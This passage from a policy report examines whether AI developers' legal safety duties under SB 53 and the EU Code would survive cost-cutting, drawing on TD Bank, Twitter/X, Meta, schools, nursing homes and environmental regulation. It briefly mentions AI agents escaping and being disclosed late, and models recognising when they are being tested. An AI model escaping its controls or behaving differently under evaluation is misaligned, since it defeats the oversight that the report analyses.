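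The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so 6,000 violations would bring the penalties to $30 million. A court could plausibly find that many violations if it counted every misled customer separately, but not if it counted each misleading statement once. An order to surrender profits has no fixed maximum and could take whatever a company had gained from the misconduct.

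The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claims that OpenAI failed to comply with SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, explains the dispute. In May OpenAI published a framework promising to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and give each risk a level from one to three. The Midas Project says the company published no risk levels for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra.

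OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed these models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It says the May document explains how its practices match legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

The dispute shows how a developer might reduce required work without removing a commitment from its framework, by doing a different assessment and arguing that it satisfies the framework. If the Attorney General agreed with the Midas Project and treated each model as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, that is probably less than the cost of a serious legal defence, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

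### Would a regulator notice the cuts?

Both sets of accusations against OpenAI relied on evidence that outsiders could find without inspecting its offices. The Midas Project compared published documents, and Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken into its systems. If a developer cut a promised team of evaluators from 12 to four, released a plausible report and had no accident, outsiders would have no comparable evidence to find.

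*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued before the law took effect that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois's audits should help from 2028. For now, even serious failures can stay hidden for some time. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

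A regulator that suspects a problem may still be unable to get evidence of it. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If a regulator struggles to get the facts about a famous cyberattack, it will probably find it even harder to prove that a team cut from 12 people to four did its work badly.

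The states' capacity to pursue such cases is hard to measure but looks limited. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, all from his office, which also handles consumer protection, health care and the environment, among other things. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, but SB 53 gives it no explicit power to inspect a developer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude in their Carnegie report that California still needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

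A downturn could reduce that capacity further. New York and Illinois charge large developers for supervision, but California does not, so its enforcement depends on the state budget. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. If that investment fell sharply, developers would have more reason to cut required work while the state had less money to catch them.

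## Do legally required functions survive cost-cutting?

Banks and social media companies had legal duties of this kind before AI developers did, and some of them cut the staff or funding for them. Toronto-Dominion Bank (TD) underfunded anti-money-laundering work in its American business for most of a decade. Twitter lost about half its employees within weeks of Elon Musk buying it in October 2022, including many who ran a privacy programme it had promised the US government. Both companies formally kept a programme and someone in charge of it, but much of the daily work was not done.

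### TD Bank's flat budget

The Bank Secrecy Act requires an American bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme with at least five parts: written policies and controls, a person responsible for daily compliance, staff training, an independent audit and checks on customers. The bank must also report suspicious activity and every cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. A large AI developer has similar duties. Its safety framework corresponds to the bank's written policies, and its incident reports correspond to the bank's suspicious activity reports. None of the five parts sets a minimum budget, but the programme must fit the bank's risks, much as the EU's Code requires resources "appropriate" to the risks of a signatory's models.

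TD's American business failed to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme from January 2014 to October 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. TD admitted these facts when it pleaded guilty, so they are more reliable than allegations in a lawsuit.

The bank had already been warned. In September 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, fined it $37.5 million for missing about $900 million of suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme. FinCEN's director complained of "poorly resourced and trained staff".

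In the years that followed, senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from one year to the next. TD spent less on anti-money-laundering work in the US in 2021 than in 2018, while its US bank's profits rose about 26 per cent. In 2019 the executive in charge of this work across the group wrote in an email of the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed roughly flat.

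TD's flat budget did harm because the bank kept growing and adding products that criminals could use. A flat budget might offer protection in a downturn, but a rule that froze safety spending at last year's level would have the same weakness at an AI developer whose models were becoming more capable.

### How the bank saved money

TD's monitoring software checked transactions against rules the bank called scenarios. Each match produced an alert that an analyst had to review, so the bank could save money by producing fewer alerts. It added no scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, and it removed at least nine. Most of its other changes also reduced alerts, as the bank intended. It largely stopped checking whether its alert thresholds were too high, testing only one of about 40 scenarios from 2018 to 2022.

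TD's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, shows how little a required control can do even when it is in place. TD began offering Zelle in April 2017 but ran none of the activity through its monitoring software until March 2020. That August it added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. One flagged personal customers who deposited more than $10,000 within five days, and the other flagged those who transferred more than $9,000 in the same period. But TD limited personal customers to $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days. Zelle deposits alone could therefore never trigger the first alert, and Zelle transfers alone could trigger the second only if a customer sent more than $9,000 of that $10,000 within five days. Still, the bank's executives were technically correct when they told OCC examiners in July 2021 that it was conducting "scenario based monitoring"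 of Zelle.

In 2015 TD's regulator, the OCC, told it to monitor high-risk customers more closely. TD put the work on hold in October 2016 for lack of resources, revived it briefly, and stopped it again in 2017, partly because of the cost. In the examinations of 2017, 2018 and 2019, TD told the OCC that the new monitoring scenarios were in development, but it never introduced them.

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD failed to monitor 92 per cent of its transactions, worth more than $18.3 trillion. It excluded most cheques from the software, as well as all domestic transfers made through the automated clearing house, the network American banks use for payments such as direct deposits.

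Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day and gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. In 2020 one branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay a total of $3.1 billion to the Justice Department, FinCEN, the OCC and the Federal Reserve. That was more than 80 times the 2013 penalty. The plea came six years after the OCC had linked nearly all of the programme's outstanding problems to delayed technology projects.

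An AI developer could let its tests become outdated in the same way. It could test its 2029 models with biology questions written for its 2026 models and still have a score to report. The EU's requirement that evaluations be state of the art forbids this, but officials can enforce it only if they notice the problem. They would have a harder job than the OCC, because bank examiners know a good deal about what money laundering looks like, while nobody yet knows all the ways an advanced model could do harm.

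TD is weaker evidence of how a developer would behave under financial pressure, because its profits were rising and it did not have to choose between compliance and survival. If a bank neglects a required function in good years, a developer with less money might well do worse, although it might also have fewer customers to monitor.

### Twitter loses the people behind its controls

Twitter was short of staff within days. The company, which became X Corp. in 2023, had been under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, since 2011. In 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order to settle claims that it had collected users' phone numbers and email addresses for security and then used them for advertising. The new order required it to assess the privacy and security risks of each new product before launch, restrict access to users'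 data, and hire an outside assessor to look for weaknesses. The FTC could demand records and question witnesses to check compliance.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) describes what happened next. It is one side's account of a dispute and relies mostly on the sworn testimony of former employees. On 4 November 2022, eight days after Musk completed his purchase, the company laid off about half of its workforce. Later that month, Musk told the remaining employees to opt in to a "hardcore" version of Twitter or leave, and many left. The team responsible for security governance, risk and compliance lost nearly half of its members. The chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer all resigned within days of the first layoffs. They had been the last three members of the committee that adapted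 the company's data policies to comply with the order.

Twitter's programme consisted of many separate controls, such as a check on who could open a database, and each was supposed to have an "owner" who made sure it worked. Lea Kissner, the former security chief, testified that about half of the security controls no longer had an owner. Damien Kieran, the former privacy chief, testified that nobody was responsible for about 37 per cent of the privacy controls. According to Kissner, cost-cutting also made it harder for the company to ensure that it used contact details only for the purpose it had given users. Misuse of contact details had led to the $150 million settlement.

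Nobody seems to have chosen these losses. The condition V + S > C assumes that a manager weighs each activity's value and the sanction it avoids against its cost. Twitter dismissed half of its staff at once, then gave the rest an ultimatum and let them choose whether to stay, so a control could lose the person responsible for it without anyone making that comparison. An AI developer that cut staff quickly across the company could lose its evaluators in the same way, even if the expected fine made them worth keeping.

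The remaining staff also had less time to do required checks. Musk insisted on an immediate launch of Twitter Blue, which let people pay for a verification badge. Kieran recalled that the product moved too fast for the company's normal privacy and security review. Another witness, the former director of security engineering, said that Twitter did not follow some of his team's recommendations, including measures to stop people from buying a badge to impersonate someone else. Twitter suspended the product the day after launch, following reports of fake accounts.

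### What held up at Twitter

Some required work survived at Twitter because people who understood it were still there and were willing to resist the company's owner. In December 2022 Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist unlimited access to Twitter's systems. Employees initially assigned the journalist a company laptop and an account, which they intended to have more privileges than an ordinary employee's. Longtime security staff feared that this would expose private data in breach of an FTC order and stepped in to limit the risk. The journalist ended up working through other people at the company, without direct access. According to a submission by the campaign group Check My Ads, the FTC told Congress in 2024 that Musk's instructions would have violated its order.

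The outside assessment also survived, but barely. The order required the first one by 25 July 2023, and Twitter had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to do it. EY was due to start work on site in January, but when it contacted Twitter in December, Twitter replied that it did not have the resources to begin. EY asked again at least weekly, and its main contact at the company changed six times in two months. In February Twitter proposed a start on 15 March, which left a little over four months before the deadline. EY doubted that it could test every control in that time, or that any executive would still be able to vouch for the programme. It resigned on 27 February.

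Twitter then had to find another assessor. In October 2023 X disclosed a report by FTI Consulting and said it showed that the company had met the order's requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Says Outside Report Shows It Followed FTC Privacy Order* (2023). That is X's reading of the report, but the programme's condition after the layoffs may not have been permanent. The departed executives could testify only about the programme as they had left it.

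X also complained about its regulator, the FTC. *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) quotes an EY partner who felt that the FTC was trying to influence the outcome of the assessment before it had begun. He said the agency had suggested it expected EY to find deficiencies. The government replied that EY had resigned because of the turnover and lack of resources at Twitter. X asked the court to end or change the settlement and to block the FTC from questioning Musk. The judge refused in November 2023 because the duties X objected to came from the FTC's order, which he said he had no power to change. He did not decide whether X had complied with the order.

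The FTC acted quickly, writing to the company on 10 November 2022, six days after the first layoffs. By X's count, the FTC sent 17 letters with more than 200 demands after Musk's purchase, compared with three letters in the five months before it. These demands did not lead the company to assign new owners to the controls that had lost theirs.

X petitioned the FTC on 15 May 2026 to end the order, according to BCSA (2026), a California state agency. The order otherwise runs until 2042. X argues that everyone responsible for the original failures has left, that it has built a world-class privacy programme, and that the order adds millions of dollars in needless costs, according to the FTC (2026), which has asked for public comment. A group of lawmakers replied that the complaint about cost "rings hollow" for a company of X's size (Office of Senator Wyden, *Wyden, Colleagues Demand FTC Reject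 X’s Petition to Evade Privacy Obligations*). X's argument about staff departures would be odd to accept, because a company could then use the departure of its staff as a reason to relax supervision of their work.

Twitter resembles an AI developer in some important ways. It was a technology company whose specialists could easily find other jobs, and its new owner was cutting costs quickly. But its FTC order settled charges about its own past conduct and gave the FTC unusually strong powers to investigate. No California agency has comparable powers under SB 53.

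### Fewer moderators, and a published number

X's European business is a simpler test because the company published a count of its moderators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to act against illegal and harmful content and to publish reports on their moderation. X's March 2024 report showed that it had cut its content moderation team by almost 20 per cent since October 2023. The team's coverage fell from 11 EU languages to seven. On 8 May the Commission demanded details and internal documents, and gave X nine days to answer the questions about moderators, according to *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (European Commission, 2024).

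The Commission noticed the cuts within about two months, without a whistleblower or an accident. It had already opened an investigation into X in December 2023, which probably helped. It could not tell from the 20 per cent cut in staff whether the team's useful work had fallen by the same amount. The loss of four languages is more informative, because moderators cannot judge a threat in a language that none of them understands.

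A penalty for the cut has been much slower to come. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an opaque archive of advertisements, and a failure to give researchers access to public data (TRT World, *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash*). The size of the moderation team was not among the grounds, and the investigation into illegal content continued. In January 2026 the Commission extended part of that investigation and opened another into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding features of the AI model Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

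X eventually proposed changes to remedy the three breaches behind the fine, and the Commission accepted them in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). An official can check for these breaches by using the website. The part of the case about whether X has enough moderators, which is a matter of judgement, has taken longer.

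Model reports from AI developers to the AI Office could reveal a shrinking evaluation team in much the same way as X's moderator count. However, only officials would see the model reports, while journalists and researchers could also read X's count.

### Meta replaces reviewers with software

Meta, Facebook's owner, has had its own privacy settlement with the FTC since 2019. It cut jobs in its risk division in October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the company had not specified how many. *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a Radical Compliance commentary for compliance professionals, cited press reports that put the number at more than 100.

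Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff in a memo that the company was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process and needed fewer people. The affected roles included the managers of its product risk programme, and Meta folded one team into a newly named regulatory compliance group, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

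This may be an ordinary gain in efficiency. A company that reviews thousands of small product changes probably does not need a person to read each one, and software applies the same rule every time. Nothing in Meta's explanation suggests that it intended to do less than the law required. But a developer that wanted to cut required work in a downturn could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

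TD's experience is a reason for caution about that explanation. Its monitoring was also automated, and the software kept running for years while its rules went out of date. Employees repeatedly proposed new monitoring scenarios, and one later told a colleague that criminals would regard the bank as an "easy target". An automated process needs fewer people to run it, but somebody still has to ask whether it is checking for the right things, and that work is easy to postpone because nothing visibly stops when it isn't done.

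Meta is the most relevant of the three companies because it develops AI models. It also cut 600 jobs from its AI division, Superintelligence Labs, in the same week as the risk review cuts. But it attributed the risk review cuts to automation, and the affected employees reviewed products for privacy and other risks. None of the cases involves an AI developer cutting safety work in a downturn.

### What made some duties harder to erode

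Court files and penalty notices are a biased sample, because a bank that kept its compliance department fully staffed through a recession would have had no reason to sign a statement of facts about it. The cases therefore cannot show how often required functions decay when companies cut costs, and some companies may well protect or even expand them. Comparing what decayed with what survived inside the same company is more useful, since both faced the same pressure.

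Duties tied to a date or a number survived cost-cutting best. Twitter needed an assessor's report by a set date, and when one firm resigned, Twitter found another. X published its moderator figures although they were embarrassing. TD kept filing reports of large cash transactions. For an AI developer, the equivalents are incident reports, yearly framework reviews and the documents due at each release.

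The quality of such work is much less secure. TD failed to name Sze as the person making the transactions in more than 500 cash reports, which covered over $400 million. A count of reports filed would still have included these reports. An AI developer could likewise file every model report on time while its evaluators did shallower tests. The EU requires those reports to include random samples of inputs and outputs, which may help officials notice.

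Continuous supervision helped less than one might hope. The OCC examined TD every year and correctly identified several of the problems, but for years TD responded with plans and assurances. The OCC could have supervised better by checking the system directly, for example by asking which Zelle payments could set off an alert. An AI regulator could ask outside evaluators to repeat a few of the developer's tests. That costs money and requires access to the model, and the states' new offices have not yet shown that they can do it.

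Naming a responsible person is not enough either. TD had an officer with relevant credentials in charge of its American anti-money-laundering programme. The woman who held the post from May 2019 to May 2023 also presented to the boards of the American business. But she needed her superior's approval for her annual budget and all hiring, and she believed that problems with the monitoring technology were outside her remit. She and her superior both boasted in their self-assessments of working within the flat budget. At Twitter, Musk took personal charge of the privacy programme and told a worried manager that he was "the single person responsible". Despite his seniority, he could not personally operate the controls that no longer had owners.

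Twitter lacked people lower down who were responsible for its controls. The order's safeguards depended on each control having an owner, and the list of owners let witnesses quantify the damage. A developer could keep a similar list, with a name beside each test, monitor and security measure in its safety framework. After a layoff, an auditor could see within an hour which ones nobody was running. The EU's Code, which extends responsibility down to operational teams, comes closer to requiring such a list than Illinois's audit clause on senior personnel.

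Finally, the penalties arrived late, if at all.

| Case | When the cut happened | Regulator's first response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank's anti-money-laundering work | Flat budgets during 2014–2023 | OCC demanded closer monitoring of high-risk customers in 2015, and criticised delayed projects in 2018 | $3.1 billion in October 2024 |
| Twitter's privacy programme | Layoffs from 4 November 2022 | FTC wrote six days later | None from the 2023 court ruling, which did not decide whether X had complied |
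| X's content moderators | Between the reports of October 2023 and March 2024 | Commission asked for documents about two months after the second report | €120 million in December 2025, for other breaches |

Regulators' first response came quickly when outsiders could see the cut, as at Twitter, and slowly when the company declined to spend more. A developer in a downturn could do either. The AI Office would probably write to it within weeks if it dismissed its evaluators in a public round of layoffs, but might not contact it for years if it left vacancies unfilled and postponed new tests.

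Even a large fine does little for a safety team if it comes six years after the team needed the money. By then the downturn could be over, the managers who made the cuts could have left, and the developer could have released several generations of models. TD could still hire more analysts and update its scenarios after the penalty, but a developer would be rebuilding its evaluations when the models it should have tested with them were already in use.

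## Does required work push out work that is not required?

TD Bank and Twitter neglected work that the law required. Safety research that no law requires is even easier to cut, and legal requirements to do other work might draw staff and money away from it.

That worry contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that mandates leave other research exposed, so a developer in trouble cuts it first, as the hypothetical company with 300 safety staff did. The other is displacement, in which required work takes resources from other research and leaves it with less than it would have had without a mandate. Any law that covers only some safety work almost automatically leaves the rest exposed. Showing displacement requires an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

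### Workers with more than one task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them can be measured. Its main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

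In the model, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which it cannot. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured output. The work is worth B to the employer and costs the worker C in effort. The best reward is then

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets when the worker does more of the other. The denominator lowers the reward if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²).

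Most of the argument depends on whether C₁₂ is positive or negative. If it is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, and each extra unit of measured work reduces unmeasured work by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The employer should then weaken the reward for measured work, perhaps to zero. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should strengthen the reward because it also increases unmeasured work.

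Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure lateness but not care or courtesy, so a builder paid for speed would neglect both. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can set quality standards and check them.

When the model is applied to AI safety, the regulator is the employer and the developer is the worker. Testing is the measured task and long-horizon research is the unmeasured one. Suppose a developer gains $3,000 from each day of testing and $3,000 from each day of research. Because the same specialists do both, another day of research costs $100 for each research day already planned that month, plus $50 for each testing day. The cost of another testing day works the same way, with the two rates swapped. The developer adds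 days of both until the next one would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 20 days of each, since 20 × $100 + 20 × $50 = $3,000.

Now suppose each testing day also avoids $1,500 in expected fines. Testing rises to 40 days, and research falls to 10.

The result reverses if the tasks help each other. Testers might record odd behaviour that researchers need to study, and researchers might build tools for testers. If each day of one task makes the next day of the other $50 cheaper, and a day of either is worth $1,000, the developer again starts with 20 days of each. The same $1,500 then raises testing to 40 days and research to 30.

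### When a legal minimum starts to matter

Most mandates set a minimum and do not pay for each extra unit, so they have no effect on a developer that already does more. If the law required 18 days of testing, the developer in the example would still do 20 days of each. Anthropic claimed in 2025 that it already followed the practices in SB 53. If so, the law can have taken little time from its research beyond what the paperwork required.

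A downturn can change that. Suppose the law requires 20 days of testing, and the value of every day of safety work falls by 30 per cent.

| Situation | Testing days | Research days |
|---|---|---|
| Good year, with or without the law | 20 | 20 |
| Downturn, no law | 14 | 14 |
| Downturn with the law, tasks compete | 20 | 11 |
| Downturn with the law, tasks help each other | 20 | 17 |

Research is exposed in both downturns with the law, because it falls while testing stays at 20 days. If the tasks compete, research loses nine days, six because of the downturn and three because of the law. If they help each other, the law saves three days of research. An outsider who saw research fall from 20 days to 17 while testing held steady might blame the law, but research would have lost six days without it.

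Whether required work pushes out other safety work probably depends on the research. An interpretability tool that detects when a model has recognised a test would help evaluators at the next release, though interpretability researchers and evaluators also compete for computing power and access to the newest model. An alignment theorist, such as a mathematician who works on definitions of agency, has less to offer evaluators but is also unlikely to be recruited for biological weapons testing, so the theorist competes with required work mainly for money.

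Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another, even if the two workers are equally able. A developer could keep separate teams for compliance and research, which would stop release deadlines from taking up the researchers' time. But both teams would still draw on the same budget, and they might share fewer ideas. The developer could also easily close a separate research team in a single decision.

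The model can also support having no mandate. It assumes that people do some work willingly and will divide that effort as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential and the two tasks compete completely for effort, the employer does best to pay a flat wage and rely on goodwill. By the same logic, someone who considers long-horizon research essential might oppose any mandate. This argument is weakest in a downturn. A developer's goodwill is part of V, the private value it gets from safety work, and a company struggling to survive has less to spare for either task. The argument also assumes that the developer's own research is irreplaceable, although universities and non-profits do a good deal of similar work.

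### Schools: a fixed number of hours

Schools are a good place to look for displacement because the school day has a roughly fixed length. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that took effect in 2002, held schools accountable for their pupils' test results in reading and mathematics.

*Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports a survey by the Center on Education Policy, an independent advocate for public schools, on how teaching time in elementary schools had changed since 2001–02. The Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 349 school districts between November 2006 and February 2007. Schools in 62 per cent of districts had added time for English or maths. Schools in 44 per cent of all districts had done so while cutting time for something else.

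Districts that increased time for English or maths added 186 minutes a week on average. Those that also cut time for other subjects and breaks cut 145 minutes a week, just under a third of the time these had before.

| Subject or period | Share of all districts that cut it | Average cut, minutes a week | Average cut as a share of earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 36% | 76 | 32% |
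| Science | 28% | 75 | 33% |
| Recess | 20% | 50 | 28% |
| Art and music | 16% | 57 | 35% |
| Physical education | 9% | 40 | 35% |

The survey relied on districts' own accounts of a change over five years, and it had no comparison group of schools not covered by the law. However, Education Week (2007), a newspaper for educators, reported that the emphasis on reading and maths was strongest in districts that had struggled to meet their targets under the law. This points to the law as a cause, since those districts had the most to fear from another bad result, but they may also have had the most pupils who needed help with reading.

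The US Education Department disputed this picture. Its press secretary, Katherine McLane, sent Education Week (2007) figures from a national study of the law, which showed that 25 per cent of elementary schools had lengthened teaching time for all pupils between 2003–04 and 2004–05, while 2 per cent or less had cut art, music or physical education by half an hour or more. These figures cover only one year, and the largest cuts in the Center's survey were in social studies and science. But McLane had a point about longer hours. Education Week's *CEP Adds Fuel to Fire of Curriculum Debate* (2008) reports that the Center's later analysis also found districts that had made room for more reading and maths without taking time from other subjects. Based on the Center's percentages, these were about 18 per cent of all districts.

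To fix this, the Center proposed requiring tests in social studies and science as well. That makes sense for school subjects, because a child's knowledge of history is about as easy to test as their arithmetic. It would not work for long-horizon research, which has no such test.

### Hospitals and nursing homes: who counts towards the minimum?

A hospital that must have more nurses can try to hire them instead of moving them from other work. In January 2004, California became the first US state to set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for general hospitals. *Staffing Changes Before and After Mandated Nurse-to-Patient Ratios in California's Hospitals* (Seratt, Harrington and colleagues, 2011) found that most hospitals increased their registered and temporary nurse staffing, and that cuts to support staff and other non-nursing staff "were not evident". A developer with money to spend could likewise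 hire evaluators instead of reassigning its researchers.

However, the California HealthCare Foundation's *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals* (2009) cites research and news reports that the number of licensed nurses rose between 2002 and 2004 while employment of unlicensed nursing assistants fell. Both accounts may be true, since they cover different groups of staff and perhaps different years. Assistants do some of the same bedside work as nurses, so they would be the obvious staff to replace when the law requires more nurses.

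Nursing homes provide clearer evidence of displacement. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, followed individual homes in California and Ohio through changes to the minimum number of nursing hours per resident. Total nursing hours rose by 5 per cent on average. But the rules counted an aide's hour of direct care the same as a professional nurse's, and the homes shifted their mix of staff towards aides. They also employed fewer indirect care staff, whose hours did not count towards the minimum.

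Residents still benefited in some ways. Chen and Grabowski found fewer citations for severe deficiencies and improvements in certain conditions that need intensive nursing. A mandate can displace other work and still do more good than harm, so evidence of displacement at AI developers would not by itself be a reason to repeal their safety duties.

The cost of a mandate affects how much other work it displaces. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists a March 2026 study of state staffing minimums for nursing homes from 2010 to 2023 (Werner et al.). According to the study's title, the minimums raised staffing with minimal impact on homes' finances and closures. Most homes could apparently absorb the cost, which makes drastic cuts elsewhere less likely but does not rule out small ones.

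An AI developer has similar choices. If a law required only a certain number of evaluators, the developer could hire cheaper, less experienced people. The EU's Code partly guards against this by listing qualifications, but SB 53 lists none. Interpretability and alignment researchers resemble the indirect care staff, since none of the laws counts their hours. Researchers who study deception by building deliberately flawed models may be closer to the nursing assistants, because their skills are similar enough to an evaluator's that a manager could move them to required testing.

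### Factories: more research, or different research?

The nearest comparison is the effect of environmental rules on research budgets. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) compared pollution-control spending with company-funded R&D in 24 groups of American manufacturing industries, using data from 1975 to 1991.

Jaffe and Palmer looked at changes within each industry over time and found that a 10 per cent rise in spending on pollution control was associated with about 1.5 per cent more R&D the following year. If compliance had simply taken money from research, total R&D should have fallen. Industries with higher pollution-control costs did less research than other industries, but that comparison is misleading because high-technology industries tend to pollute less.

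This is an average, and the link varied widely between industries. It was positive and statistically significant in a third of them, whether Jaffe and Palmer used the previous year's costs or a five-year average. It was negative and significant on both measures in only one, fabricated metal products. Jaffe and Palmer also detected no effect on patents. Companies may have spent the extra money on meeting the rules and invented little else. But patents are a crude measure here, because the patent office often assigns an invention to a different industry from the one that made it.

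Total R&D includes both research prompted by the rules and all other research, so we cannot tell from it how much a company moved from one to the other. Jaffe and Palmer acknowledge that the increase might be only "an expensive diversion" from companies' other research. They add that the supply of researchers grows slowly, so extra research in heavily regulated industries may reduce research elsewhere. In AI, a developer that hires an interpretability researcher for compliance work might take that person from a university. This is more likely in a boom, when safety specialists are scarce. In a slump, more specialists are looking for work, and the shortage is of money to pay them.

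Kneller and Manderson (2010), in *Environmental compliance costs and innovation activity in UK manufacturing industries*, could separate environmental R&D from other R&D because their British data, from 2000 to 2006, recorded spending on both environmental and total R&D. They used figures from earlier years to allow for the possibility that research affects compliance costs as well as being affected by them.

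An extra £100 of operating costs for environmental protection was associated with £5 to £6 more spending on environmental research, and an extra £100 spent on equipment to clean up waste and emissions with £10 to £12 more. But total R&D did not rise with either kind of spending. For each extra £100 of operating costs, it fell by about £19 in one version of the model and by about £118 in a version that adjusted for industry concentration, skills and trade. Kneller and Manderson conclude that environmental research may have crowded out other research.

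The gap between £19 and £118 is a reason not to rely on either number. The total R&D figures cover only about 20 groups of industries over seven years, and the corresponding results for clean-up equipment were weak or statistically insignificant. Environmental research also seems unlikely to crowd out so much by itself, because companies spent so little on it. The chemicals industry, excluding pharmaceuticals, spent the most on it relative to its size, at 0.26 per cent of value added, compared with 6.64 per cent for all its R&D. Its operating costs for environmental protection were 3.35 per cent of value added. If something reduced other research, the cost of daily compliance is a more likely cause than the research it prompted.

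Kneller and Manderson also found that the response depended on how much compliance cost. In the five industries with the highest compliance costs for their size, an extra £100 of operating costs was associated with about £8 more environmental research. In the five with the lowest, it was associated with about £6 less. A company may just pay for a standard fix when compliance costs are low, but high costs give it a reason to look for something better. If AI developers behave similarly, the EU's demand for state-of-the-art evaluations should prompt more research than the framework California requires, which developers can write loosely.

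These studies suggest that displacement could go unnoticed. Under a mandate, a developer could keep its total spending on safety research steady while spending more on evaluation science and less on scalable oversight. Outsiders who saw only the total would not see the shift.

### Why money matters more than the wording of the law

Required work seems most likely to push out other work when both depend on a resource the organisation cannot expand. Most districts that needed more time for reading took some of it from other subjects, because the hours in a school day are limited. Californian hospitals could recruit, and their non-nursing staff seem to have kept their jobs. American manufacturers increased their research budgets while also paying more to control pollution.

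In good times, an AI developer is more like the hospital than the school. After its $65 billion funding round, Anthropic could hire people to meet a new testing duty. In a downturn, the safety budget becomes more like the school day, because each post that the law protects has to come out of a fixed or shrinking total. A mandate that displaced nothing when it passed could therefore displace research years later, even if its wording stayed the same. For the same reason, we would learn little about the effect in a slump from evidence from 2025 and 2026, even if that evidence were much better.

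The school comparison may exaggerate the danger in one respect. The hours in a school timetable are fixed, so more time for one subject means less for others. A developer that wanted to keep its researchers could take the money from marketing or product development. But companies that ran short of cash in 2008 mostly protected development, so a safety team cannot rely on money being moved this way.

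### What AI developers have done since the laws arrived

No one has directly measured whether required work pushes out other safety work at an AI developer. None of the laws requires a company to publish what it spends on each safety function, and the counts of published safety papers stop in 2025, before the state laws took effect.

Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks as its models improve. Since 2025 it has also had a plan for complying with SB 53. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. At first, this looks like a mandate weakening voluntary safety measures.

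The law could plausibly have contributed. Once a developer has to follow its published framework, its lawyers may start to see every other safety promise as a liability. Managers may also feel that a company that obeys the law no longer needs to promise more than the law requires.

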